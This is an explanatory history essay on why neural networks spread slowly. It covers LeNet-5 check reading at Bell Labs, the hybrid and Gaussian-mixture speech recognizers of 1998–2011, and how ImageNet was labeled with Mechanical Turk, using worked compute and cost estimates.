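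Some good ideas are also hard to recognize on a small machine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper also found that improvements overlap. Several changes together reduced the computing needed 7.9-fold, though multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. These figures are for language models and do not carry over to image recognition, but rectified units and better starting weights also helped little with digits and much more with harder problems.

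*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of these results. Researchers may have found methods that suit big computers because their computers kept getting bigger. If so, a larger community limited to 1990s machines might have found methods that suited small ones, some of which may still be unknown. Karpathy's experiment cannot rule this out, because he could only try ideas that were already known, most of them discovered on much faster machines.

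If computing power for the same money doubles every 18 months, a 4.3-fold saving very roughly equals three years of progress and a 44-fold saving equals eight. A typical laboratory could then have afforded to develop something as good as AlexNet in 2007 or 2002, instead of 2010. The 2002 date is unrealistic because it assumes results that took seven years of experiments on much faster computers. A date around 2007 is more plausible, since GoogLeNet appeared only two years after AlexNet, so savings of that size were not very hard to find once many researchers were looking. However, those researchers also had far more computing power than a typical laboratory in 2003.

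## Why did check-reading networks not spread to other uses?

LeCun's group at Bell Labs had much of this know-how by the mid-1990s. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues scaled each unit's starting weights to its number of inputs, trained on distorted digits, and gave every weight its own step size, as AdamW later did in a different way. Banks had also bought a machine that used their network. Interest in neural networks still kept falling in the late 1990s, so commercial success was not enough to attract researchers.

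### LeNet-5

The network in the check reader was called LeNet-5. It takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels and has seven layers:

| Layer | What it does | Output | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slides six 5-by-5 filters over the image | six 28-by-28 grids | 156 |
| 2 | Averages blocks of four neighbors | six 14-by-14 grids | 12 |
| 3 | Slides 16 filters over three, four or all six grids at once | sixteen 10-by-10 grids | 1,516 |
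| 4 | Averages blocks of four neighbors | sixteen 5-by-5 grids | 32 |
| 5 | Applies 120 filters, each as large as a whole grid | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| 6 | Connects every unit to every number below | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| 7 | Compares the 84 numbers with a stored pattern for each character | one distance per character | none at first |

The network has exactly 60,000 weights, and 97% of them are in layers 5 and 6. The averaging layers make the exact position of a stroke matter less. A roughly horizontal stroke that starts at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and a stroke that ends near the bottom make a 7, even if each is a few pixels out of place.

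The stored patterns are small drawings of the characters on a grid of 7 by 12 squares, which is why layer 6 has 84 units. The drawings of a capital O and a zero are similar, so an unclear image of either produces an output close to both, and a later stage can use the context to choose between them.

### Reading a whole amount

A check gives the amount in numerals and in words, and the machine read only the numerals. On business checks the numerals are usually printed and easy to read, but locating them is difficult because layouts vary and a date or check number can look like an amount. The numerals on personal checks are easy to find but hard to read.

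The program first marked rectangles that might contain the amount and gave each a penalty based on its position, size and shape. It then cut the ink in each rectangle into pieces, deliberately making more cuts than necessary. LeNet-5 scored each plausible group of neighboring pieces as any of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. Finally, the program discarded strings that could not be an amount and chose the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

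Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ink falls into three pieces. The first is clearly a 3, with a penalty of 0.2. The other two could be halves of a badly cut 4, with a penalty of 0.3, or two separate 1s, with penalties of 0.9 and 1.1. The penalties add up to 0.5 for 34 and 2.2 for 311, so the program chooses 34. It then converts these totals into probabilities. Since e^−0.5 is 0.61 and e^−2.2 is 0.11, the probability of 34 is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.11), or about 85%. If the bank requires a higher probability, a person reads the check.

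Because the machine could reject a check and leave it to a person, it was useful long before it could read every check. According to LeCun and colleagues, a reader was worth buying if it read half the checks correctly and got less than 1% wrong, rejecting the rest. On 646 machine-printed business checks, theirs read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Their previous system had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. One percent of 646 is six or seven checks, so the error rate is rough. In a Twitter thread preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, LeCun remembers the system reading about half of all checks, printed and handwritten together, which is close to the banks' minimum.

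LeCun dates the first use of these networks to about 1994, in the cash machines of a French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne. He dates their use in banks' check-sorting machines to 1995. The system described in the 1998 paper went into several US banks in June 1996, as part of a line of machines from NCR, which AT&T then owned. The paper gives the volume as millions of checks a day in most passages but millions a month in its introduction, so the usual daily figure is not entirely certain.

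### Three weeks for one experiment

Training LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST digits took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor of a Silicon Graphics server. Training for the commercial network started with 500,000 images of characters, and 20 passes through them at the same speed would have taken about three weeks. LeCun and colleagues write that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, so they did not consider it.

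When a run takes weeks, it helps to know beforehand whether it will be worth it. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) gives a way to predict this from smaller runs. It assumes that

test error ≈ a + b/P^α

training error ≈ a − b/P^α

where P is the number of training examples and a, b and α are constants for a given network and task. Adding the two errors gives 2a, which does not depend on P. Subtracting them gives 2b/P^α, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales and therefore easy to extend.

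Suppose a network has a training error of 1% and a test error of 5% with 5,000 examples. With 20,000 examples, they are 2% and 4%. The two errors add up to 6% both times, so a is 3%. The gap between them fell from four points to two when the number of examples quadrupled, so α is ½. With 80,000 examples, the gap should be one point and the test error 3.5%. No amount of data will bring the test error below 3%, so anyone who wants 2% would need a different network.

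Cortes and colleagues used the method on an early LeNet and a new version with more filters. After training on 12,000 digits, it was clear that the new network would be better, but they wanted to know by how much before training it for three weeks on all 60,000. They predicted that its error would be less than half the old network's, and the result of the full run was close to that prediction.

By 1993 the group had evidence that larger networks with more data would keep improving, at least on digits. They presented it at NIPS in a paper with five authors, including Vapnik. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues correctly predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as databases grew. But a computer that needs three weeks for one run can do only 17 runs a year, so even this group, one of the best-equipped neural network groups anywhere, had to ration its experiments.

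### The breakup of AT&T

In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their network into a product went to Lucent, and the people who sold it went to NCR. LeCun told Mitchell that this dissolved the project and left him depressed for a while. The group had finished the technical work by then but took two years to write it up, and he says everybody had lost interest in neural networks by the time the paper came out.

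The breakup clearly did some damage. The people most likely to take convolutional networks from checks to other kinds of image no longer had engineers or a product, and LeCun himself worked on something else until 2002. But the breakup cannot explain why the rest of the field lost interest, because that had started earlier. LeCun wrote in his thread that neural networks "were becoming unpopular anyways". SVMs, which came from the same group, spread despite the breakup.

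AT&T's lawyers also gave NCR the two patents on convolutional networks, because NCR was selling the machines that used them. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* lists one of them, filed in November 1989 and granted two years later. LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was, yet he felt essentially forbidden to work on his own invention. After 2002 he worked on it anyway, hoping NCR would not notice. By his account it never did, and he opened a bottle of champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

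The patents probably discouraged LeCun more than anyone else. They covered only convolutional networks, while the field was losing interest in neural networks of every kind. Microsoft published its work on convolutional networks in 2003 despite the patents, and there was no rush of new users when they expired in 2007.

### Programming a network from scratch

A laboratory that wanted to try a convolutional network in the 1990s usually had to write all the software itself. LeCun and a student, Léon Bottou, spent about six months in France writing a program to simulate networks, including their own Lisp interpreter. LeCun continued the work in Toronto, where he spent all his time programming. The group later added a compiler so that they could turn experiments into products. LeCun has said that AT&T's lawyers would never have let them release such software freely, so other laboratories could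 not build on it.

Simard and colleagues thought this difficulty had put engineers off, and they described two of the traps. One is that units near the edge of an image have fewer connections to the next layer than units in the middle, which complicates the backward pass if each unit has to collect its own error signal. It is simpler for each unit in the upper layer to send its share of the error down to the units below. Simard and colleagues estimated that this method made training less than 20% slower.

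Programming mistakes were also hard to notice, because a network with one may still learn fairly well. Someone could easily get mediocre results from a faulty program and blame neural networks. Simard and colleagues checked their code by changing one input or weight very slightly, measuring how much the output changed, and comparing this with the slope from backpropagation. If the two disagreed, there was a mistake.

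They also suspected that some of the complicated techniques of the 1990s had only compensated for slow computers. Their computers were about 30 times as fast as those of eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the data and leave out many of those techniques. Slow computers therefore accounted for part of what looked like missing know-how.

### What other researchers could see

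Banks could see how well the check reader worked, but most researchers saw only its results on MNIST, where SVMs from the same laboratory came close. MNIST did not test much of what made convolutional networks useful, because its digits are already separated, centered and scaled to the same size. The check reader had to deal with stray marks, badly cut characters and digits of uneven height. LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet-5 could read characters from about half to twice the normal size, tilted by up to 30 degrees, or shifted up or down by about half their height. They acknowledged that the importance of this tolerance was not obvious from a test like MNIST.

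The benchmark's error rates also did not measure how much computation each method needed. The standard SVM needed about 14 million multiply-adds to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. LeNet-5's advantage mattered in a machine that had to read checks all day, but it was already shrinking. A compressed SVM with an error rate of 1.1% needed only about 60% more multiply-adds than LeNet-5.

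The commercial results also did not show how much of the success was due to the network. LeCun and colleagues gave three reasons for the improvement from 68% to 82%: a bigger network with more training data, better use of the rules for what an amount can look like, and a design that made the system easier to adjust. A sceptic could reasonably have credited the second and third. Nobody outside the group could test this without its software and the banks' checks, so although the check reader worked, it gave other researchers little they could verify or build on.

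### Where the networks did spread

Neural networks did spread to similar tasks. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading text used some kind of multilayer network trained with backpropagation. Researchers had also tried convolutional and closely related networks on faces, signatures and spoken words.

Microsoft is the best example of a company that kept using these networks. Simard had brought the method from Bell Labs, and in 2003 his group suggested using it for faxes, scanned documents and handwriting on the Tablet PC. Microsoft's researchers were still training handwriting recognizers in 2005. Having hired someone who already knew how to make these networks work probably mattered a great deal.

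Most of these tasks had small images and a market large enough to pay for labeled examples. Checks were especially convenient because people at banks were already typing in the amounts, which could serve as labels. LeCun and colleagues could train the whole system on check images labeled only with the amount, without anyone marking where each digit began. When the machine's confidence was low, the bank paid someone to read the check, as it had before. Anyone who wanted to recognize objects in photographs had no such supply of free labels. This explains much better than the patents do why the method stayed close to document reading.

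Recognizing photographs also took far more computing power than recognizing digits. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections. At six FLOP per connection, training it with 20 passes over 60,000 digits took about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP. Training AlexNet took nearly 200,000 times as much, which would have taken LeCun's processor about 1,300 years at the same speed. Cortes and colleagues had also noticed that α tends to be smaller on harder tasks, so the error falls more slowly as the data grows. A reader of both papers in 1998 had good reason to expect progress on problems somewhat harder than digits, but not on one as hard as ImageNet.

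## Why did speech recognition keep Gaussian mixtures until about 2011?

In the 1990s, speech recognition had much of what photograph recognition lacked, including hundreds of hours of transcribed recordings and several groups with working neural recognizers. Yet in a large test at the end of 1998, the leading neural system made about 50% more errors than the best conventional ones. This suggests that fashion was not the main thing holding neural networks back, because if it had been, they should have done well in fair tests.

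### How a recognizer turns sound into words

A speech recognizer cuts a recording into short slices called frames, usually 100 per second, and describes each with a few dozen numbers, such as the energy at different pitches. It then combines information about which sounds can follow each other with a score for how well each frame fits each sound.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) handles the order of speech sounds by treating each sound as a short chain of states, typically a beginning, a middle and an end. At each frame the speaker either stays in the same state or moves to the next one, so the same chains fit a slow "three" and a quick one.

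For the fit between frames and states, most recognizers used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x | q) = c₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + c_K N(x; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here x is the set of numbers that describe the frame, and q is the state. Each N is a bell curve with center μ and width σ, roughly one typical version of the sound, and the weights c add up to 1. The recognizer multiplies these likelihoods over all the frames, together with the probabilities of the state changes and the word sequence, and searches for the sentence with the highest product.

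These Gaussian mixture models were large. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes one with 9,304 states and 40 bell curves per state. Each curve has a weight, 39 centers and 39 widths, so the model has 29.4 million adjustable numbers.

A hybrid recognizer keeps the HMM but replaces the mixtures with a neural network. The network receives a frame and its neighbors and returns a probability for each state. This is P(q | x), the probability of the state given the sound, whereas the HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

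P(q | x) / P(q) = p(x | q) / p(x)

Dividing the network's output by P(q), the share of training frames that belong to state q, gives what *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) calls a scaled likelihood. The value of p(x) is unknown, but it is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which sentence scores highest.

Suppose the network gives a frame a 60% chance of being silence and a 30% chance of being the "th" in "three". If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and "th" 0.5%, dividing each chance by the sound's share of the frames gives scaled likelihoods of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.3/0.005 = 60, so the frame fits "th" 20 times better than silence. The division removes the network's estimate of how common each sound is, so that the recognizer can use better estimates from its dictionary and its model of word order (Bell 2023, *Neural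 Networks for Acoustic Modelling 2*).

### Ellis and Morgan's experiment with size

Hybrids did well while training sets were small. *Data selection and model combination in connectionist speech recognition*, a 1997 Cambridge thesis, describes them as competitive with other HMM systems but adds that extremely large training sets had exposed a problem. Researchers on both sides worried that the networks could not make good use of so much speech.

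Ellis and Morgan (1999) tested this in *Size matters*, using recordings of American news broadcasts. Their networks had a single middle layer, took in nine frames at a time and returned probabilities for 54 phonetic categories. They trained networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 middle units on 9, 18, 37 and 74 hours of speech, in all sixteen combinations. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Robinson and colleagues, who used these networks in their own system, reported that errors fell over the whole range when the network and the training set grew together.

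They then doubled both again. The figures below come from *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, slides that Ellis presented in November 1998. The last column gives the error rate for the network combined with smaller recurrent networks from Cambridge, which carry information forward from frame to frame.

| Middle units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word errors, alone | Word errors, combined |
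|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Part of the last improvement came from more accurate labels for the training frames. The largest network had about 2.5 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's 1989 digit reader. Training it required special-purpose hardware, which made about 10¹⁵ weight updates in three weeks.

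Ellis and Morgan also found that, for a limited amount of training time, the best ratio was about 25 training frames per weight. Their 74 hours of speech contained about 16 million frames, enough by this rule for 640,000 weights, which is close to the size of one of their 4,000-unit networks.

Such results did not start a race to build bigger networks. Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns for the largest systems, and their rivals were far ahead.

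### The 1998 broadcast news test

The US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a yearly comparison of speech recognizers. The 1998 test used two sets of news broadcasts, each about an hour and a half long. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues note in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the main contest put no limit on computing. Ellis and Morgan's 8,000-unit network was part of SPRACH, a hybrid system built by groups in Berkeley, Cambridge and Sheffield.

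SPRACH got 21.7% of the words wrong on the first set and 20.0% on the second. IBM's system got 14.5% and 12.4% wrong, and the system from LIMSI, a French laboratory, got 13.8% and 13.3%. Averaged over both sets, SPRACH came seventh of nine. Bell gives overall error rates of 20.8% for the hybrid and 13.5% for the best GMM system. Robinson and colleagues put their error rate at "some 30% higher" than the best, but by Bell's figures it was 54% higher.

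To catch up, SPRACH would have had to make about 35% fewer errors. The last doubling in Ellis's table cut the combined system's errors by 8.5%, and at that rate SPRACH would have needed about five more doublings. Each one doubles both the weights and the frames, which quadruples the computing, so five would need about a thousand times as much. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a three-week run of that size would have become possible in about 2013. It would also have needed some 4,500 hours of transcribed speech. This calculation is crude, but anyone who made it in 1999 would have seen little reason to switch to hybrids, especially since GMM systems were improving too.

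### Why the mixtures won

One reason was how Gaussian mixture systems handled context. The same vowel sounds different after a "t" than after a "p", so these systems gave each sound separate states for each context. With 54 sounds, there are 157,464 combinations of a sound and its two neighbors. Most are too rare to learn separately, so the systems grouped similar ones into several thousand "tied" states.

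SPRACH mainly modelled sounds without regard to context. Giving its 8,000-unit network an output for each of 9,304 tied states would have increased the number of weights from 2.5 million to about 76 million, and a single training run would have taken almost two years. Neural network researchers had found ways to handle context with less computation by using extra networks, and part of SPRACH distinguished 676 sounds in context. Robinson and colleagues had also experimented with the number of states and concluded that networks worked best with fewer than GMM systems used, which may well have been true of the networks they had enough computing power to train.

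Another reason was that GMM systems could adapt to the speaker. Using a short sample of someone's speech, a system could shift the centers of all its bell curves by a common formula to allow for a deep voice or a noisy line. This method relies on the curves describing the sounds themselves, so it could not be applied to a network, which only learns to tell sounds apart. Robinson and colleagues attributed much of their gap to the lack of any adaptation, which they said was partly due to their choice to work on other things.

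Meanwhile, the GMM groups kept refining their systems. *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* (Woodland, Hain and colleagues, 1999) describes a year of changes to a Cambridge GMM system, including a correction for the length of the speaker's vocal tract, an extra adaptation step, twice as much recorded speech and better models of word order. Together, the changes cut errors by 13%.

Networks started with an advantage because their training was discriminative, meaning they learned to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, while Gaussian mixtures learned only to describe each sound. GMM researchers then added a second training stage that adjusted the mixtures to make the correct transcript more probable than its competitors. This stage worked on whole sentences, whereas the network hybrids learned frame by frame, so the networks lost much of their advantage.

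Mixtures were also easier to train on many computers at once. Each machine takes some of the recordings, works out which bell curves account for which frames, and sends back only the totals needed to compute new centers and widths. The machines therefore communicate just once per pass through the data. Machines training a neural network have to communicate after every small batch, which would have slowed AlexNet on a cluster. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues still called the difficulty of spreading training across machines the biggest disadvantage of neural networks compared with Gaussian mixtures.

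### Was the comparison fair?

Hervé Bourlard, who had written a book with Morgan on hybrids, complained about this kind of contest three years before SPRACH lost. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) argued that choosing methods by their error rate can suppress innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would do worse at first.

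The Berkeley group, for example, tested an unusual description of sound, modeled on human hearing and expected to cope better with echoes and noise. A network using it got 39.4% of the words wrong, compared with 36.7% for a network using a standard description, so anyone judging it by that score alone would have dropped it. But when each network was combined with the Cambridge networks, the error rate was 29.9% with the unusual description and 31.1% with the standard one, because the unusual description led to different mistakes. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues called their paper on this work *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*.

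Bourlard was right that the hybrids' rivals had been refined for many more years. But the same argument could be used to excuse any new method that performs badly, and hybrids were no longer very new in 1998. Speech researchers still used networks in "tandem" systems, in which a network's outputs became extra inputs for a GMM. These systems combined the network's ability to use many frames at once with the GMM's speaker adaptation and context-dependent states. Hinton and colleagues describe this approach as the main practical contribution of neural networks to speech recognition in that period.

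By 2000, a leading speech recognition system could do without neural networks. Bell describes the one that Cambridge entered that year in a test on telephone conversations, and notes on a slide, "No neural networks!" The system used Gaussian mixtures with several kinds of adaptation, went through each recording six times, combined the answers of several models and got 19.3% of the words wrong.

### The reversal

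The first sign of change came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences on which researchers could test ideas quickly. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton started getting good results on it with deep networks pre-trained layer by layer. A network with six middle layers misidentified 22.4% of the speech sounds, while most earlier methods had got at least 24.4% wrong. But a carefully trained GMM system got only 21.7% wrong. The networks' error rate fell to 20.7% when they received the energy in each frequency band directly, without the further processing that GMMs needed.

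Results on TIMIT often fail to carry over to larger tasks, but this time they did. Dahl and researchers at Microsoft trained a similar network on 24 hours of voice searches. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu, also at Microsoft, used the same recipe on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Google and IBM followed. Hinton and colleagues summarize the results:

| Task | Hours of speech | Hybrid | GMM, same speech | GMM, more speech |
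|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
| Microsoft voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

The most striking result was on telephone speech, where the hybrid, with 309 hours of speech and no speaker adaptation, did as well as a combination of adapted GMM systems trained on 2,000 hours. On a different test set, which Cambridge's system was tested on in 2000, the hybrid got 16.1% of the words wrong in a single pass.

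The improvement on broadcast news was much smaller. IBM's GMM system already used elaborate speaker adaptation, and IBM's neural network received the adapted inputs too. The hybrid made only 7% fewer errors, which on its own would have looked like just a useful refinement. The Cambridge GMM group had achieved about twice that reduction in a single year in the 1990s.

### What was new in 2011

Much of the 2011 design was old. The formula for scaled likelihoods, backpropagation and the window of neighboring frames had all been in use in the 1990s. Seide and colleagues' experiments on telephone speech give some idea of how much each of the other parts contributed:

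| System | Adjustable numbers | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one middle layer, single frame | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| Network with one middle layer, 11 frames | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven middle layers, 11 frames | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| Same, with better labels for the frames | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| Same, without the smallest weights | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

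All the networks had 9,304 outputs, one per tied state. The network with a single middle layer and 11 frames of input was basically a 1990s hybrid with many more outputs, and it beat the GMM by less than two points. That GMM used no speaker adaptation, and a full system of the time, with adaptation and several passes, would probably have beaten this network. Adding layers without changing the number of weights lowered the error rate by another six points.

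The switch to tied states needed no deep insight. Bell says that handling context in a network was considered hard in the 1990s and that "a simple solution emerged" in 2011, which was to take the states from a GMM system. The GMM system also labeled each training frame with its state. Microsoft's researchers found that this labeling was crucial on voice search, and that labels from a better GMM system produced a better network. The neural approach therefore benefited from other people's years of work on mixtures.

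As with digits, pre-training helped little, improving results on telephone speech by less than one point. Hinton and colleagues thought most of the gain came from the neighboring frames and the tied states. They seem to be comparing these with pre-training rather than with depth, because adding layers gave the largest single improvement in the table above.

### Could the hybrids have won earlier?

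Hinton and colleagues say neural networks failed in the 1990s because neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were good enough to train networks with many layers on a lot of data. The sizes of their own networks provide a check on the claim about hardware.

In 1998, computing and data were probably sufficient to train a hybrid that beat a good GMM system on broadcast news, the task where SPRACH lost. IBM's broadcast news network had six middle layers of 1,024 units and 2,220 outputs, or about 8 million weights. It learned from 50 hours of speech, which is 18 million frames at 100 per second, so ten passes through the data would need 1.4 × 10¹⁵ weight updates. The hardware in Berkeley made 10¹⁵ updates in 21 days in 1998, so it could have trained IBM's network in about a month if the network had fitted in its memory. The speech was available too, since IBM used broadcasts recorded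 in 1996 and 1997.

The field lacked know-how and people. Someone would have had to try many layers, get the starting weights right and use tied states as outputs, and each attempt would have taken a month. IBM's result also needed a second stage of training and the speaker-adapted inputs of a first-rate GMM system. The laboratories with such systems were not training large networks, and the SPRACH groups had no speaker adaptation. A few more neural network researchers at IBM or in Cambridge's GMM group might have combined large networks with speaker adaptation by about 2000.

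But they would have gained perhaps 7%, which probably would not have persuaded the field to switch. The result that did persuade it, on telephone speech, took far more computation. Training a network with 45.1 million weights for ten passes over 309 hours of speech takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ weight updates, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly two thirds of what AlexNet needed. The Berkeley hardware would have taken almost three years. If special hardware had kept getting faster at the usual rate, one run would have taken a month by about 2006. On the graphics cards of 2009, at the speed Raina and colleagues measured, it would have taken two weeks.

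Microsoft published the telephone result in 2011, two years after such cards became available. A larger research community could plausibly have saved those two years, or about five if somebody had also kept paying for special hardware. Neglect can therefore explain perhaps two to five of the thirteen years between SPRACH's defeat and the success on telephone speech. The higher figure assumes that a larger community would have thought of training many layers on tied states as soon as the hardware made it practical. For most of the remaining years, speech researchers who kept Gaussian mixtures were using the method that worked better.

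## Was the missing ingredient labeled data?

By the late 1990s speech researchers had hundreds of hours of transcribed recordings. Researchers in object recognition had nothing on that scale until 2009, when a group led by Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who created AlexNet, wrote an epilogue for the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In it they credit the pioneers of convolutional networks but call Li's photographs "the essential missing ingredient". Their opinion deserves some weight because inventors rarely give away credit for their own success.

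The dates seem to support the view that labeled data was the missing ingredient. The basic design had existed since 1989, but a large set of labeled photographs didn't appear until twenty years later. A network of that design won the main contest about three years after that.

### Image sets before ImageNet

Li had already helped make an image set, Caltech-101, as a doctoral student. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, its makers chose the 101 categories in 2003 by opening a dictionary at random pages and picking nouns that had pictures. Li then found photographs with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. Caltech-101 became a standard test, and researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 images per category.

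Most of the sizes below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009).

| Image set | Begun or released | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2003 | 9,000 | 101 |
| PASCAL VOC, a yearly European contest | 2005 | 19,737 by 2010 | 20 |
| LabelMe | 2005 | 30,000 by 2009 | about 200 |
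| Lotus Hill (for sale only) | 2007 | 50,000 | about 200 |
| Tiny Images (labels not checked) | 2008 | 80 million | tens of thousands |
| ImageNet, first version | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1.46 million | 1,000 |

Tiny Images was much less useful than its size suggests. Its makers typed words into search engines and kept whatever came back, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues put the share of images that matched their words at 10 to 25%. In the ESP game, published in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and tried to type the same word. Players labeled millions of pictures, but only 60,000 of them were available to the public. Players preferred easy words, such as "bird" instead of "sparrow", and nobody could tell whether "bank" meant a river bank or a financial one.

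### Why a large network fails on a small set

A label chosen from 1,000 equally likely categories carries about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The 1.2 million training labels in the ImageNet contest therefore carry about 12 million bits, while AlexNet had 60 million weights to set. Krizhevsky and his co-authors found that the labels were not enough to prevent serious overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples.

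Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reduced overfitting in AlexNet with dropout and altered copies of the training photographs. From each photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the program cut a random patch of 224 by 224 and sometimes mirrored it, which allowed 2,048 versions of each photograph. Without these copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

With 30 training images per category, the labels in Caltech-101 carry about 20,000 bits in total, or one bit for every 3,000 weights in AlexNet. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since networks can do well with far more weights than examples. But the learning curves that the Bell Labs group published in 1993 also imply that more data would make a large difference. The ImageNet contest had about 400 times as many training images as Caltech-101, which would make the gap between training and test error 20 times smaller if that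 gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

Convolutional networks did well on some small datasets. They held the record on MNIST, with an error rate below 0.3%, and had easily beaten SVMs on NORB's images of toys. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, a four-layer network misclassified 11% of the images. These datasets all had thousands of training images per category. Caltech-101 had only thirty per category, so the main difficulty was overfitting, and methods with hand-designed features stayed ahead.

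A researcher who judged methods by Caltech-101 therefore had a fair reason to ignore convolutional networks. Someone who looked at NORB or CIFAR-10 had less reason, but could still object that recognizing toys or tiny pictures was not real vision. ImageNet removed both that objection and the shortage of examples. This may be why AlexNet's win changed the field when the Swiss group's wins in 2011 had not.

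### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li began the project at Princeton in 2007. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, so that a German shepherd is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and Li wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of them.

A program collected the candidate images from search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the program added words from higher up the tree ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check them all.

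Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimated how long that would take. She assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people to check every candidate, and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That would take one person 19 years of working around the clock. Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do it. Her group tried using undergraduates, then considered letting algorithms help choose the photographs. Li and Deng (2017) explain in *Where have we been?* that they gave up the second idea because a set chosen by machines can be only as good as the best algorithms of its time.

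In the summer of 2008 they discovered Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where anyone could pay people small sums to do small tasks. Workers saw the definition of a category and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Some categories needed more votes than others. One "yes" vote meant an 85% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only a 69% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, and even three "yes" votes out of three raised that to only 90%. The program therefore collected votes from at least ten people on a sample of pictures from each category and used them to calculate how reliable the votes were. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until the label was likely enough to be correct. An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

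By Li's count, ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries worked on it. The money nearly ran out. In her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, Li writes that the laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

One price from the time, on a slide by Alexander Sorokin reproduced in a Georgia Tech lecture, was $5,000 for 100,000 annotations, or five cents each. At that rate, three votes on each of 11 million images would have cost $1.65 million, not counting the rejected candidates. Li's group presumably paid much less per vote, because workers judged many pictures at once. Low wages also kept the cost down. Kauffman, who did this kind of work full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing* (2026) that it was typically underpaid.

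### When could somebody first have made it?

A group with the same plan as Li's could have started in 2006 and finished a dataset large enough for AlexNet by about 2007, two years before ImageNet came out. WordNet's creators described it in a paper in 1990, and Google's image search was good enough for Li to use for Caltech-101 in 2003. Mechanical Turk, the last tool needed, opened in late 2005. Li's group spent over a year preparing, then labeled its first 3 million images there in five months.

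A smaller set did not really need Mechanical Turk, though it was convenient. The 19-year figure was for checking 400 million candidate images, whereas the contest used 1.46 million images. If a tenth of search results are correct, finding that many takes about 15 million candidates. If three people checked each candidate, each working at two images per second, the work would take about 6,100 hours and cost roughly $61,000 at $10 an hour. Nobody keeps up that speed for long, but at a quarter of it the wages would be about $240,000, a little less than the estimated cost of developing AlexNet on System X.

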